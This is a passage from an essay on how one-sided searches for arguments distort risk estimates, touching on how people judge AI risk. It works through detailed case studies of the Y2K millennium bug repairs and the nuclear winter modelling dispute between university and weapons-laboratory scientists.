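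It isn't clear how much people weighed the content of the arguments. As a control, the pollsters included an "argument" for AI risk that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was one of the worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. Whether people used a slider, buttons or a text box also made a big difference to their answers. The poll is decent evidence that the choice of what to show people matters, but we can't learn much from it about which side has the better arguments.

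### Why worry lasts where analysis is hard

Some dangers are much easier to investigate than others, and this affects which ones people keep worrying about. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel considers someone who has just heard about a possible existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. For several such risks, a first guess of around 10% might be reasonable. If that guess is fair, getting a much clearer view of the risk should, about 90% of the time, make the person less worried.

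Suppose there are ten such risks, each starting at 10%, and researchers can fully resolve five of them. There is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that all five turn out to be harmless. The other five stay at 10% because nobody can resolve them. If the first five are harmless, anyone ranking the risks will put the hard-to-analyze ones at the top, even though all ten looked equally dangerous at the start.

Garfinkel contrasts climate researchers, who can draw on tested models and records of past temperature changes, with researchers studying AI risk, who have had to rely on analogies, abstract arguments and systems that may be very unlike future ones. Garfinkel's example of such systems is programs that play video games, but researchers can now study far more capable ones. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord ranks AI among the most concerning existential risks but also calls the case for AI risk more speculative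 than the case for any other major risk the book covers.

Garfinkel doesn't conclude that people are irrational to worry more about AI. Someone can be 90% sure that a clearer view would reassure them and still have good reason to worry until they get one, because there is a 10% chance that it would alarm them instead.

A one-sided search does more damage when nobody can measure the danger directly, because people's estimates then depend mostly on where they started and which arguments they have thought of. Garfinkel notes that some people seem to start near a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone and ask for evidence that it won't, while others start low and wait for arguments to raise their estimate. Weak evidence leaves both groups close to where they began.

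### Reading a literature with no opposition

When nobody has written the opposing case, a reader can ask the doubters for it. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* reports interviews with effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers. The interviewer spoke only to people who thought it implausible that general AI would lead to human extinction, or who thought the movement overrated AI safety, and tried to understand their arguments without changing their minds. The write-up is mostly direct quotations and doesn't show how common each objection was. Such interviews collect only objections that people already have, which are probably the ones that are easy to think of, but they cost much less than a research program.

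A reader with spare time should use it on the neglected side. In the example with 16 and 4 considerations found, another team-year of searching would turn up, on average, about three more reassuring considerations but fewer than one more worrying one. Spending a few days trying to write the best skeptical paper nobody has written yet may teach a reader more than spending a few more days reading the alarming ones.

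How the people making the arguments came to their views is also relevant. Bensinger says that MIRI began with the aim of building advanced AI as quickly as possible and became worried only after its founders' circle examined the assumption that this would go well. If so, the group's early search wasn't an attempt to justify an existing fear. That deserves some weight, though it is MIRI's own account and is weak evidence about people who joined later because they were worried.

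The reader can keep two estimates, one that takes the published arguments at face value and one that allows for arguments nobody has looked for. The allowance should depend on what is known about the search. A flat discount, such as halving every figure worried researchers give, penalizes those who have looked carefully for objections as much as those who haven't. It also gives anyone who knows about the discount a reason to double their figures.

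Allowing for one-sided search matters most when a case rests on many weak considerations. If engineers photograph a crack running through a bridge support, it hardly matters that nobody has searched at length for reasons to think the bridge is safe.

Some selection affects every widely shared claim, so using this discount as an all-purpose excuse would dismiss evolution along with astrology. In the example, learning that the search was lopsided takes a reader from 92% back to their starting 50%, but gives them no reason to drop to 5%. To go below 50%, they need actual objections, and more of them than such a short search would be expected to find. The discount should also shrink as skeptics do more work. If they search for ten years and find very little, that is evidence that the danger is real.

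## Why doubters rarely do the work, and the Y2K case

Skeptics rarely spend even a year investigating a danger, because the work is slow and brings little reward. It takes one sentence to say that a type of microchip might fail, but showing that it won't requires finding the chips, testing them and working out what depends on them. A skeptic who finds no danger has a dull result to publish. One who wrongly dismisses a danger may be blamed for a disaster, whereas people who urged a needless precaution can usually say that it worked. And when a skeptic is right, the savings go to everyone who would have paid for the precaution.

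Some invented numbers show how much uneven blame matters. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on a repair that would prevent a $5 million failure. It should skip the repair if the chance of failure, p, is below 20%. A manager who recommends skipping it gets a bonus worth $5,000 if nothing goes wrong and loses a job worth $200,000 if something does. The manager expects to gain only if:

(1 − p) × 5,000 > p × 200,000, which means p < 2.4%

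Anywhere between 2.4% and 20%, the manager will recommend a repair that the company would be better off without.

Incentives can silence worried people too. In *The Millennium Bug*, the computer security researcher Ross Anderson (1999) recalls working at a bank in 1986, when the head of computer security warned that a new accounting package stored years as two digits and would start to fail in 1999. The bank's leaders had already approved the package and were furious. Anderson's boss resigned the following February, and the bank eventually spent heavily on the problem. By the late 1990s, it was riskier to say that the problem was small than to warn about it.

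### Two digits for the year

The bank's package had the fault known as the millennium bug, or Y2K. Programmers had dropped the "19" from years to save space when memory was expensive. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives a price of around $1 per byte for one early-1960s machine. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would get 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000. It might then print nonsense, reject the record or crash. Sorting by date would also put 2000 before 1999.

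Some Y2K errors appeared years before 2000. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), the software engineer Martyn Thomas describes a 104-year-old woman in Winona, Minnesota, who was invited in 1992 to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

Programmers could expand every year to four digits, or keep two digits and have the software read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. Embedded systems, the chips inside equipment such as lifts and pumps, caused more alarm. Owners of the equipment often didn't know where the chips were or whether they used dates.

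### What it cost, and who made the forecasts

Nobody has a reliable figure for the total spending. Tech Monitor reports early estimates from Gartner and International Data Corporation (IDC), two companies that sell research on the technology industry. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists several more, including one from the US Commerce Department. Brown and Campbell (1999) explain the Commerce Department's estimate in more detail in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*.

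| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, several years before 2000 | World | $300–600 billion |
| IDC, before 2000 | World, 1995–2001 | $297 billion |
| IDC, a separate estimate | World | $320 billion, of which $134 billion in the US |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |
| Gartner | US | $150–225 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US | About $100 billion |

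Gartner and IDC also disagreed about current spending. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Study Says Y2K is Now Consuming Large Chunks of IT Budgets* (1998) reports that Gartner put Y2K work at 30% of that year's IT budgets and IDC put it at 6%, though IDC also counted technology spending outside IT departments. IDC found that companies were postponing other work instead of increasing their budgets, according to the same journal's *Sooner or Later, It Adds up to Real Money* (1998).

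Many of the forecasts came from firms that sold advice or repairs, and governments passed them on. In March 1999, Australia's foreign ministry warned the cabinet that up to half of the world's companies and governments could suffer at least one critical failure, at a total cost of up to $3.2 trillion, according to released cabinet papers cited in The Canberra Times (*Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*). Brown and Campbell describe Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, as one of the few analysts who predicted a worldwide recession.

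Anderson had seen sellers' forecasts fail before. Computer manufacturers had sponsored research concluding that the average firm couldn't survive long without its computers, which gave firms a reason to buy a second mainframe. Then an IRA bomb in London's Bishopsgate destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms, and reportedly none went out of business.

### Why so few people objected

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He had taken part in the debate himself, writing in newspaper columns in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated.

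In Quiggin's view, managers had little to gain from proposing "fix on failure", which meant leaving most systems alone and repairing any that broke. If a system failed, they would take the blame, and a jury would probably side with anyone who sued, because the fault was easy to understand and a complete software repair had been possible, though very expensive. Managers who paid for full repair were safe, because they could credit the repairs if nothing happened.

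Others had their own reasons to go along. By 1997, Thomas says, most audit firms had told clients that auditors couldn't approve their accounts without proof that their critical systems would work. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, which forced customers to buy replacements. Consultants made money from the repairs, although Quiggin thinks they amplified an existing fear rather than creating it by lobbying. Officials could present full repair as the sensible middle position because a few people were predicting the end of civilization.

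Quiggin argues that society would have benefited from more doubt about Y2K, but that the doubters would have suffered most of the consequences of being wrong. Even habitual doubters mostly kept quiet. In *An echo of Y2K* (Crooked Timber, 2009), Quiggin can't recall any global warming skeptic who publicly supported "fix on failure", or repairing systems only after they failed, and asks readers for counterexamples.

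Finance ministries were an exception. The Australian Treasury called the foreign ministry's submission "overly pessimistic" and expected a small economic effect, though the federal government still spent A$544 million on Y2K. Anderson's sources said the British Treasury didn't believe in the problem at all and was holding back money. The treasuries' doubts fit Quiggin's account fairly well, since a treasury is one of the few bodies that gains directly when someone else's precaution proves unnecessary.

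Lawsuits explain less of the Y2K response than Quiggin suggests. Quiggin says only English-speaking countries responded on a large scale, partly because they rely more on litigation. But according to some analysts cited by the Senate Special Committee, Denmark and the Netherlands spent about as much per person as the United States.

People who worked on the repairs overwhelmingly thought them necessary. John Koskinen, who ran the White House's Y2K council, testified in early 2000 that he didn't know "a single person working on Y2K" who thought otherwise, according to the Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly*. They knew the systems best, but people who thought the work was pointless had good reason to do something else.

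### Places that spent less

If the danger was as large as forecast, countries and businesses that did little should have suffered. Italy, the usual example, first convened its official Y2K body in February 1999, and one British group advised travelers to stay away around the new year, but the country had no serious trouble. In Australia and New Zealand, which had prepared heavily, the worst computer failure reported in the first hours was a bus ticket machine printing the wrong date.

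Italy hadn't ignored the problem, however. Thomas quotes a comparison of countries' 1999 spending per telephone line by the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. The gap was wider over the whole period because Americans had started years earlier. The Commerce Department's $100 billion comes to about $580 per line, so if Italy did nearly all its work in 1999, it spent roughly a sixth as much per line.

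Some Y2K repairs in Italy happened without the government knowing. Umpleby (2017), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, describes a January 2000 conference of Y2K managers, where the biggest surprise was how early multinational companies had begun working with local suppliers abroad. When Italy's coordinator started checking with key utilities, they said the problem was already fixed.

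Repairs were also cheaper for late starters. In 1996, they cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Thomas says automated tools instead cut it to a few pennies. Early starters had also published lists of vulnerable equipment, so others knew which equipment to check.

Quiggin replies that borrowed knowledge couldn't have protected a country if safety depended on checking huge numbers of individual devices, and that if it could, Australia could have waited and borrowed it too. The first point is a good argument against the more extreme warnings about embedded chips. The second is limited, because somebody had to develop the tools and lists before anyone could borrow them.

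Small businesses are a better test than Italy. The United States had more than 23 million of them, officials worried that many weren't ready, and multinationals had little reason to repair their computers. Few of them reported failures. Koskinen's council explained that small firms tended not to report problems they could fix quickly, which Quiggin reads as an admission that fixing systems after they failed had worked. Some of these firms probably benefited from suppliers' software updates, but this is still the strongest evidence that much of the checking was unnecessary.

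### Failures, and failures that didn't happen

Thomas, who led Deloitte's Y2K consulting for several years, has the opposite stake from Quiggin and thinks the repairs were a major success. Engineers found that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile system would have stopped working. In mid-1998, a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to January 1, 2000, and the reactor shut down. Thomas still accepts that people exaggerated the threat somewhat, partly to sell things and partly to get anyone to act.

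Thomas lists dozens of faults that got through, including a faulty Y2K repair that cut off American satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Managers at the conference Umpleby attended classed 80% of failures as insignificant, 16% as causing brief interruptions and 4% as causing significant ones. Companies and governments had no incentive to report problems. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Such underreporting could hide billing errors, though hardly anything as visible as a national blackout.

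The worst documented case was in Sheffield, England. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* describes an official inquiry into a program at the Northern General Hospital that estimated pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. From January 4 to May 24, 2000, the program got mothers' ages wrong, so the hospital told 150 women, most of them over 35, that they were at low risk when they were at high risk. Four gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions.

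Hospital staff had noticed that the results looked odd but thought they were seeing a different mix of women. This is a serious problem for fix on failure, which works only if people recognize a failure when it happens. A plausible wrong number can be harder to notice than a locked door. Quiggin would have repaired in advance the few critical systems that had to be available continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system, but a program that processed blood tests probably wouldn't have qualified.

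### Why the quiet settled so little

A successful repair and a false alarm look alike afterwards. The historian Zachary Loeb, whose doctoral thesis *Approaching Midnight* (2023) is a history of Y2K, told WEKU (2024) that when people do what a crisis requires, others often "remember it as being a joke".

A quiet new year in a country that made thorough repairs is only weak evidence that the danger wasn't real. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that unrepaired systems would have caused serious disruption. After thorough repairs, a quiet new year might be 90% likely if the danger was real and 95% likely if it wasn't. Seeing one would then lower their estimate only to 49%.

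In a country that did nothing, a quiet new year might be only 20% likely if the danger was real. The same observation would then lower the estimate to 17%. If repairs made elsewhere also protected that country, a quiet new year might be 60% likely, and the estimate would fall only to 39%. These numbers are invented, but much of the argument about Italy is over whether the right figure is closer to 20% or 60%.

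A careful evaluation could have narrowed the range. Neither Australia nor the United States compared the costs of its program with its benefits. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that almost no serious peer-reviewed research exists on the size of the problem or the alternatives, and that skeptics like him got "vindication, but no credit".

Several readers who had worked on the repairs disagreed with that essay. One had written software for medical laboratories and had found faults that would have affected pathology services for millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin agreed that the repairs were a success for large organizations with critical systems that relied on dates, but he complained that everyone else received the same advice. He sat on the board of a government body that had no such systems but was still advised to check its microwave ovens. The remaining, narrower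 disagreement is about which systems were worth checking in advance.

### What people could have tested in 1998

Sampling would have helped to answer that. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. The Senate committee says tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Suppose someone in 1998 had picked 300 chips at random and set their clocks forward. If the true failure rate was 2%, the chance of no failures would have been 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. Finding none would have all but ruled out the forecast. It couldn't have confirmed a rate as low as 0.001%, which would take a sample of about 300,000.

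Some companies tested their own equipment for Y2K problems. Kraft checked 832 of the controllers that ran its food production and found that 83 used dates, and three of those (about 4%) had Y2K problems. In 1997, Chrysler set the clocks forward at an entire assembly plant, and the security system stopped anyone from getting in or out. Testing a whole site this way can reveal failures that tests of single devices would miss, but nobody could do it with a national power grid.

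In a useful research program, researchers would have sampled each kind of system, recorded what went wrong, and found out how long a repair would take and whether an ordinary user would notice the fault. They would then have applied the usual test for a precaution to each system, counting both the harm done before the fault was fixed and the cost of fixing it as part of the loss.

A $50 inspection isn't worthwhile for an office computer with a 10% chance of showing the wrong date, if the error would cost $20 to fix. But a $5,000 inspection is worthwhile for a laboratory program with a 1% chance of giving patients wrong results, if those results would cost $1 million.

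Anderson helped carry out something close to this at Cambridge University, whose 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges used everything from office computers to particle accelerators. He was fairly worried at first. In July 1998, he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5% and the chance of no measurable economic damage at only 20%. Fear of the bug was also part of why he had bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well.

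The departments then listed their systems and tested the critical ones or asked the suppliers about them. Most were fine, and most of the rest only needed someone to reset the date. None of the faults they found would have seriously affected the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored them until January 2000. Some departments had exaggerated their needs, and one asked for a new microwave for its staffroom.

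The survey is also an example of how slow a refutation can be. The university set up its committee at the start of 1998, the departments answered in early 1999, and Anderson's paper is dated December 11, 1999, less than three weeks before the deadline. Journalists had given his warnings in 1997 and 1998 massive coverage but found his reassurance boring.

Sharing results would have saved much of this effort. Britain's hospitals all wrote to the same equipment makers and got back evasive letters that lawyers seemed to have written. The Medical Devices Agency, which was responsible for the safety of their equipment, refused to run a clearing house, saying it would be irresponsible to pass on claims it couldn't verify. It could have tested common systems itself and published the results. For the Sheffield program, setting the clock forward and entering a 37-year-old's date of birth would probably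 have exposed the error within minutes.

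## Nuclear winter and its few modelling groups

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from a nuclear war would cool the whole planet for years. Unlike the year 2000 computer problem, which anyone could test for by setting a computer's clock forward, it can't be tested at full scale. People have therefore had to judge it almost entirely from computer models, which only a few small groups have built.

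In the nuclear winter hypothesis, nuclear explosions set cities on fire. Under the right conditions, the many fires in a city merge into a firestorm, a single rising column that draws in air from all sides and carries soot upward. Rain soon washes most soot out of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Soot that reaches the stratosphere above it can stay for years, because no rain falls there and sunlight warms the dark particles, lifting them higher. This soot would reduce the sunlight reaching the ground, and temperatures and rainfall would drop. Frosts would shorten the growing season, and people would starve, including in countries that took no part in the war.

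The amount of soot that stays up is a product of several inputs:

soot aloft = cities hit × area burned in each × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that escapes the rain

Suppose fire burns 13 km² in each of 100 cities, the same area that burned in Hiroshima, with 25 grams of burnable material on every square centimeter. That is 325 million tonnes of fuel. If 2% of it becomes soot and rain doesn't wash out 80% of that soot, 5.2 million tonnes, or 5.2 teragrams (Tg), stay in the atmosphere. With only 1 gram per square centimeter, the total drops to 0.2 Tg, and probably lower, since a weaker fire doesn't lift its soot as high.

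Errors also multiply. If the burned area, the fuel, the share of fuel that becomes soot and the share of soot that escapes could each independently be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the soot estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. Uncertainty about how long the soot stays up adds to this.

### The winter of 1983 and the autumn of 1986

In 1982, the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that nuclear attacks could start forest fires whose smoke would darken the sky for a while, as Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) recount in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*. A year later, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, pointed out that cities hold far more fuel than forests. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton nuclear war, temperatures in the middle of continents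 fell to between −15°C and −25°C. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no oceans or horizontal winds.

The public heard about the result before most scientists could read it. Sagan described it in Parade, a Sunday newspaper magazine, on October 30, 1983, and a conference opened in Washington the next day with help from a public relations firm. The journal Science published the paper on December 23. Sagan also drew the political conclusion that even a first strike that met little retaliation could ruin the country that launched it (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). Edward Teller, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, called Sagan a "propagandizer". On the science, Teller mostly argued that the effects were too uncertain to predict.

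Other climate modelers checked the TTAPS results quickly because they already had better tools. By March 1984, a team at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a civilian laboratory in Colorado, had published a three-dimensional simulation. Two of its members, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 1986 that the cooling would be much milder, roughly 10°C in a northern summer, because oceans would keep the continents warmer than TTAPS had calculated and the smoke would be patchy and partly wash out. They considered a global apocalypse extremely unlikely but still expected serious damage to crops.

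The climate scientists who made this correction had no weapons program to defend, and Schneider spent much of his career warning about climate change. Worried researchers can evidently correct one another when a subject is famous enough to attract several groups with the tools to study it.

Sagan's next prediction did worse. In 1991, the Iraqi army set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and Sagan warned that the smoke might disrupt the Asian monsoon. Andreev (2026) reports in *Опасения подтверждаются*, an article for the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, that the smoke blocked 75–80% of sunlight locally but rose no higher than about 6,100 meters and soon washed out. Scattered oil fires aren't a firestorm, so this was weak evidence about burning cities, but it suggested that Sagan had been too confident. Smoke from large wildfires in British Columbia did reach the stratosphere in 2017.

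### A smaller war and a smaller field

Interest faded for most of two decades after the Cold War. In 2007, Toon and Turco returned to the subject with the Rutgers climatologist Alan Robock and others. Robock, Oman, Stenchikov and colleagues simulated a war in which 100 Hiroshima-size bombs hit cities in the subtropics (*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, 2007). The bombs had less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenals, yet cooling and reduced rainfall lasted for years. Robock and colleagues attributed this to the large amount of fuel in modern cities and to strong subtropical sunlight, which heats the smoke and makes it rise high into the atmosphere.

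In the standard scenario, India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs and 5 Tg of soot enters the upper troposphere. Mills, Toon and colleagues simulated this with a more complete climate model in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014). They found that the soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. The ozone layer would thin by 20–50% over populated areas, and killing frosts would shorten growing seasons by up to 40 days. Toon and others later estimated that temperatures would drop by an average of 1.25°C for several years, with about 0.5°C of cooling persisting for over a decade.

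The same few people keep appearing in this research. Turco and Toon both co-wrote the TTAPS paper, and Toon had been Sagan's doctoral student. Georgiy Stenchikov worked on the Soviet calculations in Moscow before moving to the United States.

In 2013, Andrea Stenke and colleagues, mostly in Switzerland, simulated the India-Pakistan war with a climate model from a different family and also found major cooling. Toon reviewed their paper (Toon, 2013, *Interactive comment on "Climate and chemistry effects"*). But Stenke's team assumed soot amounts from 1 to 12 Tg and didn't simulate the fires that would produce the soot. The climate part of the 2007 result therefore got its first outside check after six years, and the fire part, where most of the uncertainty lies, got its first after eleven.

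### Where the Los Alamos result came from

The check on the fires came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, another nuclear weapons laboratory. Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fireball and the burning of a target area, then passed the resulting soot to a global climate model. The simulated fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 km. No run produced a nuclear winter. Significant effects on global surface temperature were mostly in the far north and ended within five years.

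They also ran the climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed at 9 to 13 km, as the university scientists had done, and got a similar cooling. This was probably the study's most useful result, because it showed that the two groups hardly disagree about what soot does once it reaches that height.

The meteorologist G. D. Hess (2020) compared the two groups' assumptions in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*. The last column of this table shows roughly what each difference contributes.

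| Input | University and NCAR scientists | Los Alamos, 2018 | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate model | Community Earth System Model | The same model | Almost none |
| Fuel per square centimeter | 12.6–94.5 g in the top 50 targets | About 0.9 g | Large, through both soot and height |
| Fuel that becomes soot | A small share, from fire measurements | All the carbon that burns | Narrows the gap, by a factor of 10–100 |
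| Soot produced | About 6.3 Tg | 3.7 Tg | Factor of 1.7 |
| Height and rain | 20% lost to rain, the rest placed at 9–13.5 km | Most below 9 km, where 78% rains out within two months | Factor of about 3 |
| Type of fire | Firestorm | Mass fire without a firestorm | Included in height |
| Air around the fire | Allows for storm clouds that the fire creates | Dry and stable | Unknown |

The factors in the table come from a short calculation. Hess notes that the soot in the Los Alamos run lasted about as long as in other studies that injected only 1 Tg. If it had the same effect as 1 Tg, the university scientists' 5 Tg is five times as much. That 5 Tg was what remained after rain had removed a fifth, so they had assumed about 6.3 Tg at the start, 1.7 times the Los Alamos figure. The remaining factor of about three comes from how much soot stays up.

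The soot totals were similar, but the groups disagreed much more about fuel. Los Alamos assumed far less fuel but counted all the carbon that burned as soot. Its scientists later said this made their soot total 10 to 100 times too high. If a realistic share of the carbon had become soot, their fires would have produced between 0.04 and 0.4 Tg of it.

The fuel figure was low because of the choice of target. Because they work at a weapons laboratory, Los Alamos scientists were reluctant to model a bomb falling on a foreign city, so they used a suburb of Atlanta, which critics identified as the area around the East Lake country club. An institution's position can evidently distort a study even when nobody prefers a particular answer.

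### The exchange that followed

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the simulated suburb had too little fuel to produce a firestorm and that the simulated winds were too strong. A firestorm usually needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimeter, winds below 3.6 meters per second, and half the buildings in an area of about 1.3 km² or more burning at once. They also objected that dry air in the simulation removed the storm clouds that help lift smoke, and that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, while Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours.

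Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019) answered with new simulations in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* Raising the fuel from 1 to 4 grams only about doubled the soot, and raising it to 72 grams increased the soot only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. In the 72-gram run, about 1.5 of 24 Tg of soot (6%) reached the stratosphere. This was hardly more than the share in one of their low-fuel runs, so more fuel alone didn't lift a much larger proportion.

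The Los Alamos researchers agreed that their simulation hadn't produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because concrete buildings would collapse into rubble that smolders instead of burning fiercely. They defended simulating only 40 minutes of the fire by arguing that paper and other light materials burn first and produce most of the soot that can reach high altitudes. The two sides even disagreed about the wind speed in the simulation. Redfern and colleagues, who include Toon and Bardeen, give it as 6 meters per second at the surface, while the Los Alamos reply gives 2.4.

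In 2018, the Los Alamos scientists called significant global cooling from such a war highly unlikely. In their reply a year later, they conceded more than their tone suggests, writing that researchers had to fill critical gaps before anyone could meaningfully assess the probability, which also undercuts their own earlier conclusion.

Redfern and colleagues then tested the objection about dry air. They ran sixteen simulations of fires burning for 90 minutes, varying the wind, humidity and stability of the air. Moisture had the largest effect and carried smoke higher, which partly supports the objection, while strong wind kept smoke lower. But their model didn't let rain remove smoke, so they couldn't tell whether clouds would wash out more soot than they lifted. The simulated fuel was logging debris, at 1.3 grams per square centimeter.

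In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, Teller's old laboratory, made the most informative comparison. They simulated the same 100-bomb war with different amounts of fuel. When 1 gram of fuel per square centimeter burned, the soot soon washed out and had no average effect on the global climate. When 16 grams burned in 100 simultaneous fires resembling historical firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface, by about 1 to 1.5°C according to ZME Science. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

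The Livermore and Los Alamos scientists are each roughly right about the fires they chose to simulate. The Livermore result leans toward cooling in one respect, because the scientists didn't model rain removing soot inside the fire plume. They also assumed the firestorms that Los Alamos considers unlikely. Of the two cities that nuclear weapons have destroyed, Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki didn't, probably because of its hilly terrain.

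### Who paid, and whether it matters

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, sponsored both laboratories' studies, with other support from the Department of Energy. Livermore's internal research fund also lists the 2020 paper under *Modeling Nuclear Cloud Rise and Fallout in Complex Environments*, a project on how debris from nuclear explosions spreads. Robock and Toon's team received about $3 million in 2017 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on global catastrophes. Each line of research therefore had a sponsor with a prior interest in the subject.

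Ross, a historian, argues that weapons laboratories aren't neutral critics because they benefit from a strategy in which a nuclear first strike is credible, and Sagan's argument threatens that strategy. Ross also complains that laboratory scientists don't collaborate with university colleagues, who learn about the laboratories' work from conferences and publications. In 2023, Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos told a National Academies committee that scientists should be "very even handed", and mentioned that other countries might not take the climate effects as seriously as the United States. Ross takes this as evidence of the laboratories' thinking. The remark about other countries was a brief aside, but what those countries believe doesn't affect how high soot rises.

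The laboratories have an interest in the answer, and so do some of their opponents. Robock campaigns for nuclear disarmament, and Sagan argued against first strikes while the science was still new. But sponsors don't seem to simply dictate results, since Livermore reported substantial cooling with dense fuel, and Los Alamos reproduced its opponents' cooling when it used their soot assumptions. Ross accepts that criticism of the university scientists can be legitimate.

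The laboratories' motives may have been useful in one way, because they gave the laboratories a reason to look for flaws that nobody else had examined in eleven years. The laboratories also had the computers to do it. It is worrying that this work depended on an interested party choosing to do it. A foundation or science agency could have paid a neutral fire laboratory to check the 2007 soot estimate in 2008.

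### What the late criticism changed

By 1986, climate scientists had weakened the 1983 claim that nuclear war would freeze the continents. The Los Alamos and Livermore studies later weakened a different claim, that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would more or less automatically cause a decade of global cooling. That outcome depends on whether dense cities burn as firestorms, and the cooling might be shorter even if they do.

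Researchers with different sponsors, and in some cases different climate models, have all found that several teragrams of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet for years. The critics have done much less to test the most alarming modern scenario, a war between the United States and Russia that puts about 150 teragrams of soot into the upper atmosphere. Hess reports, though, that Jon Reisner's later, preliminary simulations of a 100-kiloton bomb over Los Angeles or Chicago produced no firestorm.

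New papers can make the evidence look broader than it is. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates deaths from sunlight after the ozone layer thins, using existing simulations with 5 and 150 Tg of soot. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports a finding by Zhihong Zhuo's team in Montreal that such a war could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. These studies provide some evidence about the effects of soot in the stratosphere, but more studies like them wouldn't strengthen the case that the soot would get there.

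There is little historical evidence about the effects of such fires. Robock and Zambri (2018) looked for a drop in temperature after American bombers burned 461 km² in 69 Japanese cities in 1945. Those fires covered about a third of the area in the India-Pakistan scenario and were spread over six months. They couldn't formally detect any cooling, but the smoke, sunlight and temperature records were too uncertain to rule it out. Andreev reports that researchers have recently used the logbook of the Enola Gay, the plane that dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, to estimate how high the city's smoke rose. The plane's navigator noted 97 minutes after the explosion that the cloud was gone.

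### The 2025 review and the UN panel

Congress asked for an independent review in a 2021 defense law, and the NNSA paid for it. The National Academies published the review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in 2025. The committee didn't say which side is right, ran no models of its own, and gave no probability of a nuclear winter. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but understand much less about how countries would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond.

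The National Academies committee also proposed four wars for researchers to study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It assumed that countries would use only half their stockpiles, whereas some earlier studies had assumed they would use everything. The committee's main finding was that researchers had done too little modeling and too little testing of models. It recommended that US agencies organize comparisons in which different groups run the same inputs, a form of independent reanalysis.

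Researchers could make several of the missing measurements without exploding a bomb. Nobody has good figures for the amount of burnable material in most cities, and the Los Alamos claim about concrete in India and Pakistan rested on images from Google Earth. Researchers could survey a few hundred buildings in Lahore or Delhi. They could also burn furnished rooms, with and without rubble on top, and measure the soot. It is harder to find out how much of it storm clouds would remove, though aircraft can sample the smoke above large wildfires.

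None of this seems to be happening on any scale. CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), the announcement for Toon's October lecture at Stanford, calls measurements of smoke from burning buildings "now non-existent" and says that no federal agency has set up a research program. It also says that scientists have written thousands of papers on the extinction of the dinosaurs but only tens on the possible effects of a nuclear war.

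The United Nations has started its own study, its first since 1988. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says the General Assembly created the panel in December 2024 and will receive its report in 2027. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for it, according to Ross, and the United States abstained. The panel's 21 experts cover fields from radiation to agriculture. It consulted governments and outside groups in New York in April 2026 and held sessions in Geneva in September.

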